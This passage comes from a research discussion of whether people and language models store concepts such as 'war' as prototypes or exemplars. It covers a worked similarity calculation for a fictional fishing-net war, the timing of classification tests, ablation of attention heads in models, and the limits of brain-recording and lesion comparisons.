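The last column is the best test of prototypes against exemplars. If someone's prototype is an average of 50 wars, adding one more can change any feature by at most 1/51, or about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the exemplar model, one similar war can change the classification much more. Suppose a new dispute has a total similarity of 0.05 to the wars someone remembers and 0.10 to other events, so the probability of "war" is 0.05/0.15, or 33%. If the dispute differs from the fishing-net war in one feature, adding that war to memory increases the total similarity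 to wars by 0.2, and the probability rises to 0.25/0.35, or 71%.

### Results that fit several theories

All five theories can explain how a model could lose facts about dates and commanders but still classify conflicts well. To challenge exemplar theory, the researcher would also have to remove what the model had learned about the fighting itself.

Evidence that people and models rated some wars as more typical than others would also prove little, because prototype and exemplar theories both predict this, and it can happen even with concepts that have exact definitions. Studdiford and Lupyan cite an earlier finding that many people who correctly say 798 is even also say it is "less even" than 400.

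*Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (2018) argues that prototype and exemplar theories differ mathematically only in how many points represent a category. So someone with 20 prototypes for different sorts of war might react to the fishing-net war much as an exemplar theorist would expect.

The researcher should also test classification at several points while people and models learn about the fictional war, because the results can depend on when the test is given. In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024), a prototype model fit people's choices better than an exemplar model for the first five blocks of a sorting task, each with 56 trials. The exemplar model fit a neural network's choices better from the second block onwards.

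Scores near zero don't prove that there is only one store, either. The "war" direction might contain facts about famous wars, or the interventions might have damaged the model's ability to read the questions.

### Why the same behaviour may have different causes

If a person and a model make the same mistakes about invented conflicts, both might be comparing the conflicts with remembered wars, or one might be using a theory of why groups fight.

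Studdiford and Lupyan tried to explain one such resemblance. In one of their questions, a coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to choose whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. About 79% of people correctly answered "colder", but fewer than 1% did when a stew replaced the coffee. Models were also sensitive to these irrelevant details. When the researchers ablated the attention heads most sensitive to them, Gemma 4 12B's answers became less like people's. Ablating random heads, or heads that responded to the relations that determine the answer, had less effect.

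They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on matching patterns. The interventions support this for the models, although ablating the detail-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more, so general damage may partly explain why the models then resembled people less. People could have made the same mistake for another reason. They may assume that a speaker who mentions a stove has a reason to mention it, and conclude that the stove heated the stew.

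Brain recordings wouldn't necessarily answer the question. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) points out that a correlation between a model's activations and brain activity shows that the representations are similar, but not whether the stages of processing are separable. A model and a brain could represent "war" and "riot" in similar ways even if only one of them stored the concept apart from the facts.

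An ablation changes a model immediately and leaves the rest of it unchanged, while a patient with a brain injury may have had years to find other ways of answering. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) treats the effects of damaging a model as a stress test of its behaviour, not as evidence of what the damaged part normally does. If weakening the "war" direction in a model produced the same separation score as a brain injury in a patient, the model and the patient would have lost similar abilities, possibly through different kinds of damage.
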